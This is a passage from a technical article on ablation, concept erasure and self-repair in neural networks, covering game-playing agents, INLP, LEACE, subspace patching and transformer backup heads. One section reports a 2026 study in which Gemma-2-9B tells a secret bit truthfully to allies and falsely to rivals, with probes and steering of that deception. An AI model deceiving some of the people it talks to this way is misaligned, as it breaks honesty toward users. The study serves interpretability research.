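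Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the researchers conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. This is plausible because the edits left 117 channels of the same layer untouched. But the difference could also arise because raising a single activation only crudely imitates how cheese normally affects these channels. Copying the 11 channels' activations from a maze with real cheese on the target square would be a fairer comparison.

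Making the single-channel edit stronger did not make it as effective as editing several channels. If one later unit added up the 11 channels, a large enough change to one channel could have the same effect as small changes to all of them. The failure suggests that different later units take input from different cheese channels, or that they respond badly when one input goes far beyond its usual range.

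One intervention removed the cheese signal much more completely because it covered the whole layer. The researchers recorded all 128 channels with the agent at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the difference from the layer's activations while the agent played. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so only the other squares test the method. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In two of the mazes shown, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but in a third it did not. The difference recorded in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

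### Clamping the whole group in Heist

Heist comes from the same collection of games as the maze, but its agent has several targets. It must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. For a master's thesis, a researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game and found that it used the same channels for all three keys and the gem, though the channels responded to each target at different strengths.

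Negative activations were important. They covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to collect, and moved towards zero once the agent had collected it. One channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 later.

The test used a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one target in each arm. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. When the experimenters clamped the activations in three arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test, although the others were open. They then tried clamping fewer channels. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm every time, whichever target was in it. Leaving one of those 13 unclamped lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent.

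Zeroing worked here because it covered enough of the group. The effect of leaving out a single channel fits the pooling account well, since one intact channel was sometimes enough to make the agent enter an arm that the other 12 marked as finished.

But this doesn't show that the clamped channels lost all their influence, or that the other 19 channels carried no information about the targets. The agent was choosing between arms, so the signal from a clamped arm only had to become weaker than the signal from the intact arm. A maze with a single arm, where the agent either enters or doesn't, would be a stricter test.

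The choice of zero matters even more, because later layers in this network normally receive activations near zero from places where the agent has finished. In Li and Janson's terms, clamping an arm to zero is spoofing as well as deletion, since it falsely signals that nothing is left to collect there. In another experiment that supports this interpretation, adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first in 94 percent of runs, as if it already had the blue one.

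Clamping also sets positive activations to zero, so it can't show by itself that the negative ones carried the signal. Rectification, which raises only the negative values to zero, could show this. If it kept the agent away just as reliably, zeroing the positive values would be unnecessary for the effect.

These results come from one environment and one small architecture, and mostly from a single saved copy of the network. The pattern of negative activations also appeared at other points in training, but the roles of individual channels changed, so the list of 13 channels may apply only to that copy.

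### Plans and memory in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and harder levels require planning many moves ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network that keeps some of its activations from one move to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels and runs through all the layers three times before each move.

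The network stores its plan in a form that researchers can read directly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. Most of these represent one direction, and others combine several. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

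Ablating the channels completely would have been too destructive. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole remembered hidden state with its average at the start of each move, the network solved no levels. So to compare groups of channels, they erased only each channel's memory by setting its previous value to zero and letting the network recalculate it from the observation and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the current board but could no longer store a plan between moves. This also kept its activations closer to those in training.

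| Channels with memory erased | Number | Drop in solve rate | Drop per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 0.98% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 1.12% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 0.28% |

The network had little redundancy at this scale. Erasing 37 of the path channels did slightly more damage than the 36.1 percent expected in proportion to their number. If the channels were spare copies of one another, the 22 that were left should have kept the damage small.

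Channels that represent the same direction may do different jobs. Some hold moves planned for the next ten steps or so, and others hold moves further ahead. Suppose one box must be pushed right through a square now, and another must be pushed down through the same square later. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel keeps the second until the square is free. Using several channels in successive layers also lets the plan spread faster, since each convolution moves information by only one square. Losing one of these channels could slow planning even if others represent the same direction.

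The network kept about 42 percent of its original solve rate after losing the memory of every path channel. Some levels may need little stored information, because the agent sees the whole board and can work out a new plan before each move. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This recovery differs from pooling over the remaining channels because the network can recompute what it lost.

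The small drop for the other 37 channels doesn't mean that the network hardly needs them either. Eight of them hold only the next action, which the network works out afresh at each move, so erasing their earlier contents should have little effect. But the network needs these eight to turn its plan into an action. Four of them, one for each direction, extract the next move at the agent's own square. Max pooling then copies the strongest activation in each to every square of a matching channel, and the final layers use these four pooled channels to choose an action. For example, if the "down" channel has an activation of 0.9 at the agent's square and the other directions are near zero, the pooled "down" channel is high everywhere. Pooling discards the agent's position, but the final layers don't need it to choose a direction.

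Editing these pooled channels made the agent take a different action in 99.7 percent of cases, compared with 86.3 percent for the box-movement channels. A plan can be spread over dozens of channels and still pass through only four at the end, so how well the network withstands an ablation depends on which stage the experimenter ablates.

Edits to the stored plan can also fail because they cover too few squares. The 2024 study changed a box's planned direction at its current square but not the plan for the surrounding squares. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the resulting contradictions may explain some of the network's mistakes. Changing a channel at one position is therefore a much weaker test than changing the whole channel.

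Negative activations matter in Sokoban too. When a planned path runs into a wall, the activations at the wall squares become negative, and this spreads back along the path and weakens it until another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these negative values with their absolute values. This kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. In one level, the network kept planning a route through the wall. The intervention is harsher than rectification because it turns evidence against a path into evidence for it. Setting the values to zero would show whether removing the negative signal is enough to keep the plan from weakening, or whether the effect depends on the positive signal that replaced it.

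An ablation can also leave an agent with two active plans instead of one. Channels for different directions normally inhibit each other, so the stronger plan suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers zeroed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels.

The path-channel ablation covers one trained network. In four others, an automatic method found 28 to 36 channels that predict future moves, with similar connections between them, so this way of storing plans is probably not specific to one training run. The researchers caution that other architectures and games may produce different algorithms.

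### Ablations that did stop the behaviour

In some agents, silencing a few units or one type of unit has a large effect. Banino and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a recurrent network on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. According to DeepMind (2018), units resembling the brain's grid cells emerged without anyone designing them. The team then built the network into a larger agent and trained it to find goals in virtual environments. When they silenced the grid-like units, the agent's measurements of distance and direction became significantly less accurate, according to Synced (2018).

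One reviewer wanted to see this kind of lesion in the object-recognition networks from which researchers had decoded location. But a pooled code also loses accuracy when an experimenter removes a large part of it. Silencing grid-like units can show that the grid pattern itself matters only if it does more harm than silencing the same number of equally active units without that pattern.

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) later trained a related recurrent network for path integration in several environments. In every environment, the joint activity of one group of units kept the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Theorists expect this shape from grid cells, but most of these units looked more like band cells, which respond in parallel stripes. Pruning the whole group impaired path integration, while pruning the units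 with the most grid-like patterns did not. The network and task differed from those in the DeepMind experiment, so this doesn't refute that result, but it suggests that a unit's resemblance to a well-known cell type is a poor guide to whether the network needs it.

Lesions look even simpler to interpret when few units are active, sometimes misleadingly. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents that play the Atari game Freeway, several of which had only a handful of active units in their first fully connected layer. Removing one agent's two active units lowered its score from 21.2 to 0, but removing another's four active units lowered its score only from 22.0 to 21.9.

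Another agent in the study had no active units in either fully connected layer and still scored 21.1, because the network's biases made it press "up" all the time. Redundancy does not explain this result, since an agent can score about 21 this way without using anything it sees. An ablation therefore can't lower that score by removing information about the traffic.

The drop to zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Expert agents in the same study scored between 33.3 and 33.8, while an agent scoring 21.2 did no better than constantly pressing "up". Its two active units may have done little more than make it consistently favour that action.

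Another agent's results strengthen this interpretation. Removing the five active units of its first fully connected layer lowered its score from 20.8 to 0, but removing the active units of the second layer left it at 22.4. The first layer can influence the agent's actions only through the second, so if the agent had needed information from the first layer, removing the second layer's active units should have been just as harmful. More likely, silencing the five units made the second layer output a misleading signal. That would be an extreme case of spoofing, and setting the units to their average values instead of zero would probably have preserved much of the score.

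### Explanations that compete with pooling

In CoinRun, the maze, Heist and Sokoban, several channels of a layer carry information about what the agent is looking for, avoiding or planning. Intervening on more of those channels generally had a larger effect. We would expect this if later layers pool over channels, but part of what survives could have other causes.

An agent often gets more than one chance to react. Suppose the CoinRun agent has five frames in which to jump over a buzzsaw, and its chance of reacting in each frame is independent. To clear 61 percent of the buzzsaws, it needs only a 17 percent chance of reacting in each frame, because 1 − 0.83⁵ is about 0.61. Real frames are far from independent, but the example shows how a badly weakened signal can still produce fairly good play. The reverse can happen in Sokoban, where mistakes may be irreversible. An agent that makes a fatal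 mistake in 1 percent of its moves completes only 61 percent of 50-move levels. The 39 percent in CoinRun and the 57.6 percent in Sokoban therefore can't be compared as measures of how much information each ablation removed. Comparing the policy before and after the ablation on the same frames would be a better measure.

The edited agent might also rely on surface cues. The CoinRun researchers suspect that their agent recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels, and it once mistook its own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. A channel that responds to a patch of grey might therefore help the edited agent avoid buzzsaws without being a general buzzsaw detector. The ablation would still have failed to remove the feature, because this channel carries information about buzzsaws, but the channel would not be a second copy of the one removed. Redrawing the buzzsaws in other colours could distinguish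 a second copy from a channel that responds only to grey, provided that the unedited agent still recognises the redrawn buzzsaws.

Spoofing is the hardest explanation to rule out. The later layers never learned how to respond when other channels detect a buzzsaw but the buzzsaw channel is silent. They might respond to the other channels alone, or produce a response that happens to be a jump. The random channels in the maze experiment help control for this kind of disturbance. A similar control in CoinRun would silence other channels with comparable activity.

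The edited CoinRun agent has a failure rate of 12.76 percent. Fitting a decoder to the 31 untouched channels would show how much of that rate comes from lost information and how much from the frozen weights that take those channels as input.

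## Removing a direction or a subspace instead of a unit

The CoinRun edit removed a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, but nearly all the weight was on a single channel. If many units carry a feature, it is natural to remove a direction with weight on all of them. This removes the parts of the feature that single-unit ablation misses, but only if the feature lies along one direction and the experimenter finds it.

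### Projecting out a shared direction

The projection from the CoinRun edit, *P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖², keeps only the activity at right angles to *v*. Suppose two units respond equally strongly to a feature, so that an amount of 3 produces the activations (3, 3). The direction is *v* = (1, 1), and *P* turns any pair of activations (*a*, *b*) into

((*a* − *b*)/2, (*b* − *a*)/2)

The pair (3, 3) becomes (0, 0), so a later unit that averages the two outputs 0. Zeroing only the first unit would have left (0, 3), whose average is 1.5, half the original signal.

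The removed direction must weight the units in proportion to how strongly each responds to the feature. If the first unit responds twice as strongly as the second, a feature amount of 3 produces activations of (6, 3). Projecting out (1, 1) changes these to (1.5, −1.5), and a later unit that subtracts the second activation from the first still gets 3. Projecting out (2, 1) instead gives (0, 0).

Projection also affects any other information the units carry. If the removed direction weights two units equally, an input that activates only the first one, at 2, changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1). A rectified unit is never negative, so later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Ablating a direction can therefore cause spoofing, just as zeroing a unit can.

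*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* compares ablating a unit with removing a direction in a language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the model separates function tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words, such as "Nintendo". Ablating the unit's output changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Projecting the function/content axis out of the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of equal norm. For an axis that tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228, and it rose to 442 after a second pass through the training data. The increase in loss was greater at the relevant positions, by a factor of 1.6 for function words and 4.2 for sentence boundaries.

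The paper concludes that in a redundant network, researchers who ablate units instead of directions will systematically underestimate a feature's importance. The results support this, but the two main numbers can't be compared directly, because the first is a change in loss and the second is a ratio. If removing a random direction raised the loss by 0.00001 nats, removing the function/content axis would raise it by only about 0.0015. A random direction is also a weak control in a layer with 768 dimensions, because it usually contains little of the layer's variance. Removing any axis along which activity varies a lot would probably do more damage, whatever the axis represents. A stricter control would be to remove an unrelated direction with the same variance.

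### Iterative nullspace projection

Experimenters usually have to learn the direction from examples. The obvious method is to train a linear classifier to detect the feature and project out the direction it uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that another classifier can often still detect the feature afterwards. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore repeats the removal:

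1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of activations to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

One test of INLP used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In this test, 7,500 words were labelled male-biased and 7,500 female-biased, according to where each lay along the line from "she" to "he". Before INLP, a linear classifier could distinguish the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, about chance.

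Removing learned directions worked better than removing directions chosen by hand. Removing the differences between ten pairs such as "woman" and "man" left a linear classifier's accuracy at 80.7 percent, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the embeddings.

Part of that number may come from the method, because the direction a classifier uses to read a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the activations. In the earlier example, one channel responds to buzzsaws and grey objects, and a second responds only to grey objects. If *f* is the buzzsaw signal and *g* an independent grey-object signal, the channels hold (*f* + *g*, *g*). A classifier learns to subtract the second channel from the first, so it uses the direction (1, −1). Projecting that direction out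 leaves *f*/2 + *g* in both channels, so buzzsaws still raise both. A second round removes (1, 1), which leaves both channels at zero and so removes the grey-object signal too.

But a buzzsaw changes only the first channel, so it moves the average activations along (1, 0). Projecting out that direction leaves (0, *g*) and removes the buzzsaw signal in one step.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this idea on the gender experiments. Its main method, Mean Projection, removes the direction between the average activations of the two classes. One projection prevented linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less. INLP did better on a test of gender associations, but most of its extra effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor measure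 of how widely a network spreads a feature.

### When no linear classifier can recover a concept

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for success. Let *X* be a layer's activations and *Z* the class. A linear predictor gives each class a score *b* + *Wx*. No linear predictor can do better than a constant one, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation:

E[*X* | *Z* = *i*] = E[*X*] for every class *i*

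A loss is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The standard training losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex.

Within a class, the average loss of a linear predictor is at least the loss of its average prediction, *b* + *W*E[*X* | *Z* = *i*]. If all the class means are equal, this average prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than any constant.

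The condition is also equivalent to zero covariance between every unit and every class label, because

Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) = P(*Z* = *j*) · (E[*X*ᵢ | *Z* = *j*] − E[*X*ᵢ])

where *Z*ⱼ is 1 for inputs in class *j* and 0 for the rest. An experimenter therefore has to remove only the directions in which activations and labels covary. Two classes have at most one such direction, and *k* classes have at most *k* − 1.

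Many edits meet the condition, and the method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. Its formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − E[*X*])

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions; it no longer stands for the classifier's weights. *Q* then picks out the part that covaries with the concept, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*.

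In the buzzsaw example, suppose half of all images contain a buzzsaw and *f* is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. LEACE replaces *f* with its average, which changes (*f* + *g*, *g*) into (½ + *g*, *g*). An ordinary projection along (1, 0) would also delete the first channel's response to grey objects. LEACE keeps this response because it uses the second channel to calculate how much of the first channel's activity comes from the buzzsaw.

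### A concept that linear erasure leaves intact

Suppose a single number *x* is +1 or −1, equally often, for class A, and always 0 for class B. Both classes have a mean of 0, so they already meet the LEACE condition. If we code A as 1 and B as 0, with half the inputs in each, a linear predictor *b* + *wx* has an average squared error of

½[(1 − *b*)² + *w*²] + ½*b*²

The *w*² term can only add error, so the best choice is *w* = 0 and *b* = ½, which ignores the input. But ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), which is |*x*|, equals 1 for every A and 0 for every B. So the two rectified units that can carry a signed number can also separate these classes perfectly.

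Applying LEACE to *x* changes nothing, because *x* has no covariance with the concept to remove. An experimenter who checked only with linear probes might conclude that the layer had lost the concept, even though the next layer could still detect it without error.

Even in this example, a linear classifier can still do better than chance. Labeling everything above ½ an A gets every B and half of the As right, which is 75 percent overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss, but it does mean the guarantee is weaker than "no linear classifier can tell". Ravfogel and colleagues use a definition based on accuracy, and by that definition a linear classifier can still detect the concept.

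*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the share of pairs in which a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Suppose *x* is +1 for two thirds of class A and −2 for the rest, and always 0 for class B. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the AUROC is two thirds. An AUROC above 0.5 after an erasure therefore doesn't prove that the class means still differ.

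A nonlinear layer can also make the hidden information linearly readable. For the original classes, the rectified pair is (1, 0) or (0, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B. The class means are (½, ½) and (0, 0), so a linear classifier can separate the classes again. This is why *LEACE* also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn.

Scrubbing the pair removes the direction (1, 1), which leaves (½, −½) or (−½, ½) for A and (0, 0) for B, up to a constant added to every input. The two classes again have equal means, but another pair of rectified units could still separate them. Scrubbing must therefore continue until the last linear readout, where no nonlinear step remains to recover the concept.

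How often this matters in trained networks is an empirical question. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggests that fundamentally nonlinear erasure may therefore be unnecessary. If the activations are jointly normal and the concept depends only on one weighted sum of them, removing the covarying direction removes all information about the concept, because uncorrelated weighted sums of such activations are independent. But rectified activations are not normal, because many of them are exactly zero.

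The word embeddings show why linear tests are not enough. After 35 rounds of INLP, a network with one layer of rectified units still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support-vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so an experimenter who tried only that one would have seen no sign of the gender information.

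*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the iterative approach by training a neural network as the probe. For each input, it removes activity along the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. This direction can differ between inputs, whereas a single projection removes the same directions from every input. In the example, a probe that detects |*x*| would push +1 down and −1 up. Researchers still have to test the result with new probes, because another network may still detect the feature.

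### Copies and complementary parts

If a decoder still works after an experimenter removes a direction, the rest of the layer may hold another part of the feature rather than a second copy of it.

Suppose *x* and *y* are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and the feature is *x*² + *y*². The feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. A decoder that can square its input and receives only *x* would estimate the feature as *x*² + 1, with an error variance of 2. If we remove *x*, a new decoder using only *y* would estimate it as *y*² + 1 with the same error variance, so the units look interchangeable.

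But a decoder with both units can recover the feature exactly. Removing *x* raised the error variance from 0 to 2, so the layer lost information about the feature. If *y* had been a copy of *x*, combining them would have been no better than using either alone.

To test for redundancy, an experimenter should therefore compare a decoder fitted to the whole layer with one fitted to what remains after the removal. Comparing the removed direction with the remaining ones can give the wrong answer. For the same reason, a series of successful INLP classifiers does not show that the network stores the concept redundantly.

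### Removing a property to test whether a network uses it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties affect the predictions of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They removed a property from the representation of each word, passed the result to the model's word-prediction layer, and measured how often the layer still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

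| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Words correct before | After random removal | After property removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.00% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 7.05% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 94.12% | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 94.12% | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53% | 94.00% | 92.56% | 83.14% |
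| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.00% | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09% | 94.00% | 93.86% | 94.32% |

The coarse part-of-speech result is the clearest evidence that the model uses the feature, because removing 264 random directions lowered performance by only about 4 points, while removing the chosen ones lowered it by 32. The dependency result is much weaker evidence, because INLP removed 738 of the representation's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

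A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it affected word prediction. With only six properties, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a property can be easy to decode and still be unimportant for word prediction.

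That result depends on the task. In those tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter a little when the model has to guess the word from its context.

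A drop in accuracy can also come from other information that INLP removed along with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy rose to 97.26 percent for coarse part of speech but only to 73.78 percent for dependency, so removing dependency had also destroyed other information. Retraining makes the part-of-speech result less conclusive, because the same procedure also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on an undamaged representation.

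The LEACE condition suggests that these removals were far larger than necessary. The coarse part-of-speech labels have 12 classes, so equalising the class means requires removing at most 11 directions, whereas INLP removed 264. For the start of a phrase, it requires removing one, whereas INLP removed 36. A smaller edit would make it clearer whether the damage came from removing the property itself.

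### An erasure that changes nothing

When removing a property leaves behaviour unchanged, the result is informative only if the removal worked. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a case where it did not. The language model Gemma-2-9B had learned to report a secret bit (0 or 1) it was given truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu used INLP to remove subspaces of one to eight dimensions from two of the model's 42 layers, then trained a new probe to recover the bit from what was left. Decodability is the probe's AUROC, or 1 minus the AUROC if that is higher.

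| Directions removed | Decodability, layer 24 | Decodability, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it still told allies the truth in at least 99.8 percent of trials after every ablation. But a simple probe at layer 24 could still recover the bit almost perfectly, so this result does not show that the model doesn't use its representation of the bit.

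Even at layer 32 the removal was incomplete. To estimate what a probe could score by chance, Jayabahu shuffled the labels and refitted the probe 20 times. The 95th percentile of those scores was between 0.576 and 0.581. Two results in the table were below 0.600, the tolerance Jayabahu had chosen, but all of them were slightly above the shuffled-label range. Jayabahu therefore drew no causal conclusion from the unchanged behaviour.

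The rise in decodability between four and eight removed directions is odd, because removing more directions cannot add information if the larger subspace contains the smaller one. The probe may have caused the rise, since it had only 420 examples to learn from and 3,584 activations per example. When the subspace itself was fitted on too few examples to determine it, removing two directions at layer 32 left decodability at 0.727 instead of 0.600.

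Another experiment shows that the model uses something in this layer's activity. Replacing all of that activity with activity from an ally trial flipped the model's answer to a rival in every case. But this also replaced everything else the layer carried, including information about who was asking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bit.

A probe can read the bit accurately without finding the direction that matters for behaviour. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish them. Jayabahu trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together, and it read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 on new rival trials. At layer 32, its direction was about 57 degrees from the first probe's.

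Jayabahu then pushed activity along each direction in a version of the model that followed an instruction to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, pushing along the first direction moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16 and 93 percent. The second direction, which was better for decoding the truth, moved it only between 37 and 52 percent. The best direction for decoding a feature may therefore be a poor one to ablate if the aim is to change behaviour.

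### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

A change in behaviour can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of the activity that lies in a chosen subspace with its value on another input. They showed that a patch can activate a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use to carry a feature, and so change the output as if that feature had changed.

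Three units are enough to produce this error. Suppose a network's output is the first unit's activation plus twice the third's. The first and second units both respond to buzzsaws, but the output doesn't depend on the second. The third is always 0 on real inputs, though it would change the output if it became active. An experimenter chooses the direction (0, 1, 1), which combines the second and third units.

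| Input and intervention | Used unit | Ignored unit | Dormant unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buzzsaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buzzsaw | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No buzzsaw, patched from a buzzsaw input | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Buzzsaw, direction projected out | 1 | ½ | −½ | 0 |

Patching makes the network react to a buzzsaw when there is none, and projecting out the direction makes it miss a real one. The unit that normally carries the signal never changed, even though both results suggest that the experimenter has found the network's buzzsaw direction. The ignored unit only supplies the intervention with information about whether there is a buzzsaw, and the dormant unit carries that information to the output.

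Patching single units would not cause this error here. The ignored unit has no effect on the output, and the dormant unit is 0 on both inputs, so replacing either one's value does not change the output. Patching a direction can cause the error because a direction can combine a unit that varies with the feature and one that affects the output, even if no single unit does both.

Makelov and colleagues examine what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful to the network's own computation, but they do not reject subspace patching. In this example, an experimenter could patch the direction's two units separately. Neither of these patches would reproduce the effect, whereas patching the first unit alone would change the output from 0 to 1 using a value that unit takes on real inputs.

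## When later layers change their response after an ablation

When the bar detector loses its rising-edge channel, the other two channels respond as before, and the agent still jumps because their sum is large enough. In a deeper network, components after the ablated one can also change their output, because its output was part of their input. Researchers call these changes self-repair when they partly restore the original output.

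Nearly all the evidence on self-repair comes from transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer keeps a running total of activity for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's total to another's, MLPs (layers of ordinary units) process each total separately, and both add their outputs to the totals. At the end, the model normalises the total and computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to a given logit. This contribution, called the component's direct effect, excludes any influence through later components.

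### Pooling, backup, opposition and rescaling

Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit of the right answer and the rest of the network adds 2. A later component B does one of three things, and an experimenter sets A to zero.

| What B does | A | B | Rest | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling: adds 3 regardless of A | 4 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 2 | 9 → 5 |
| Backup: adds 3 only when A is silent | 4 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 2 | 6 → 5 |
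| Opponent: subtracts three quarters of A's output | 4 → 0 | −3 → 0 | 2 | 3 → 2 |

With passive pooling, the logit falls by A's full direct effect, and the model still answers correctly only if 5 is still the highest logit. With a backup or an opponent, the logit falls by only 1, so the output alone can't distinguish them. The backup replaces the missing signal, which it has to get from somewhere other than A. For example, it could compute ReLU(3*s* − A), where *s* is 1 if the feature is present. The opponent doesn't replace any signal, and the logit falls by 1 because A's net contribution was already only 4 − 3 = 1 before the ablation.

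Normalisation can shrink an ablation's effect on a logit even if no other component changes its output. The final normalisation step divides the running total by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the total is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, and the logit is the first number after dividing by the length, 0.6. Removing a component that wrote (4, 4) leaves (2, 4), which has a length of about 4.47, so the logit falls to about 0.45. Subtracting the component's direct effect of 0.4 from the original logit would have predicted 0.2.

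This division scales every logit by the same factor, so final normalisation can't change which token ranks first, apart from the effect of any constants the model adds afterwards. It can raise a logit that the ablation lowered without correcting a wrong answer.

Convolutional networks could also contain backups and opponents, since a channel can inhibit channels in the next layer. Results from transformers don't establish whether training produces them in these networks. Rescaling is less likely in networks with batch normalization, which normally divides by fixed constants after training.

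### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to the other person. The correct next word is "Mary", and three late heads, called name movers, copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 percent.

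Wang and colleagues then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the gap, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these heads resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John", the wrong answer. Two other heads, the negative name movers, pushed the output away from the right name even in the intact model. The researchers speculated that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

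When later layers in GPT-2 compensate for an ablated component, one suspected cause is dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair of this kind therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

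McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In the examples they show, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The later the ablated layer, the more of the response came from the MLPs. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less, rather than from attention layers contributing more.

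McGrath and colleagues' 70 percent figure refers to the logit of a single token, not to the share of a feature's information that survives the ablation. They did not determine whether the attention layer whose contribution grows also replaces other features that the ablated layer normally supplies.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and narrow tasks to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

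self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head loses a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation.

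Part of the repair came from normalisation. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

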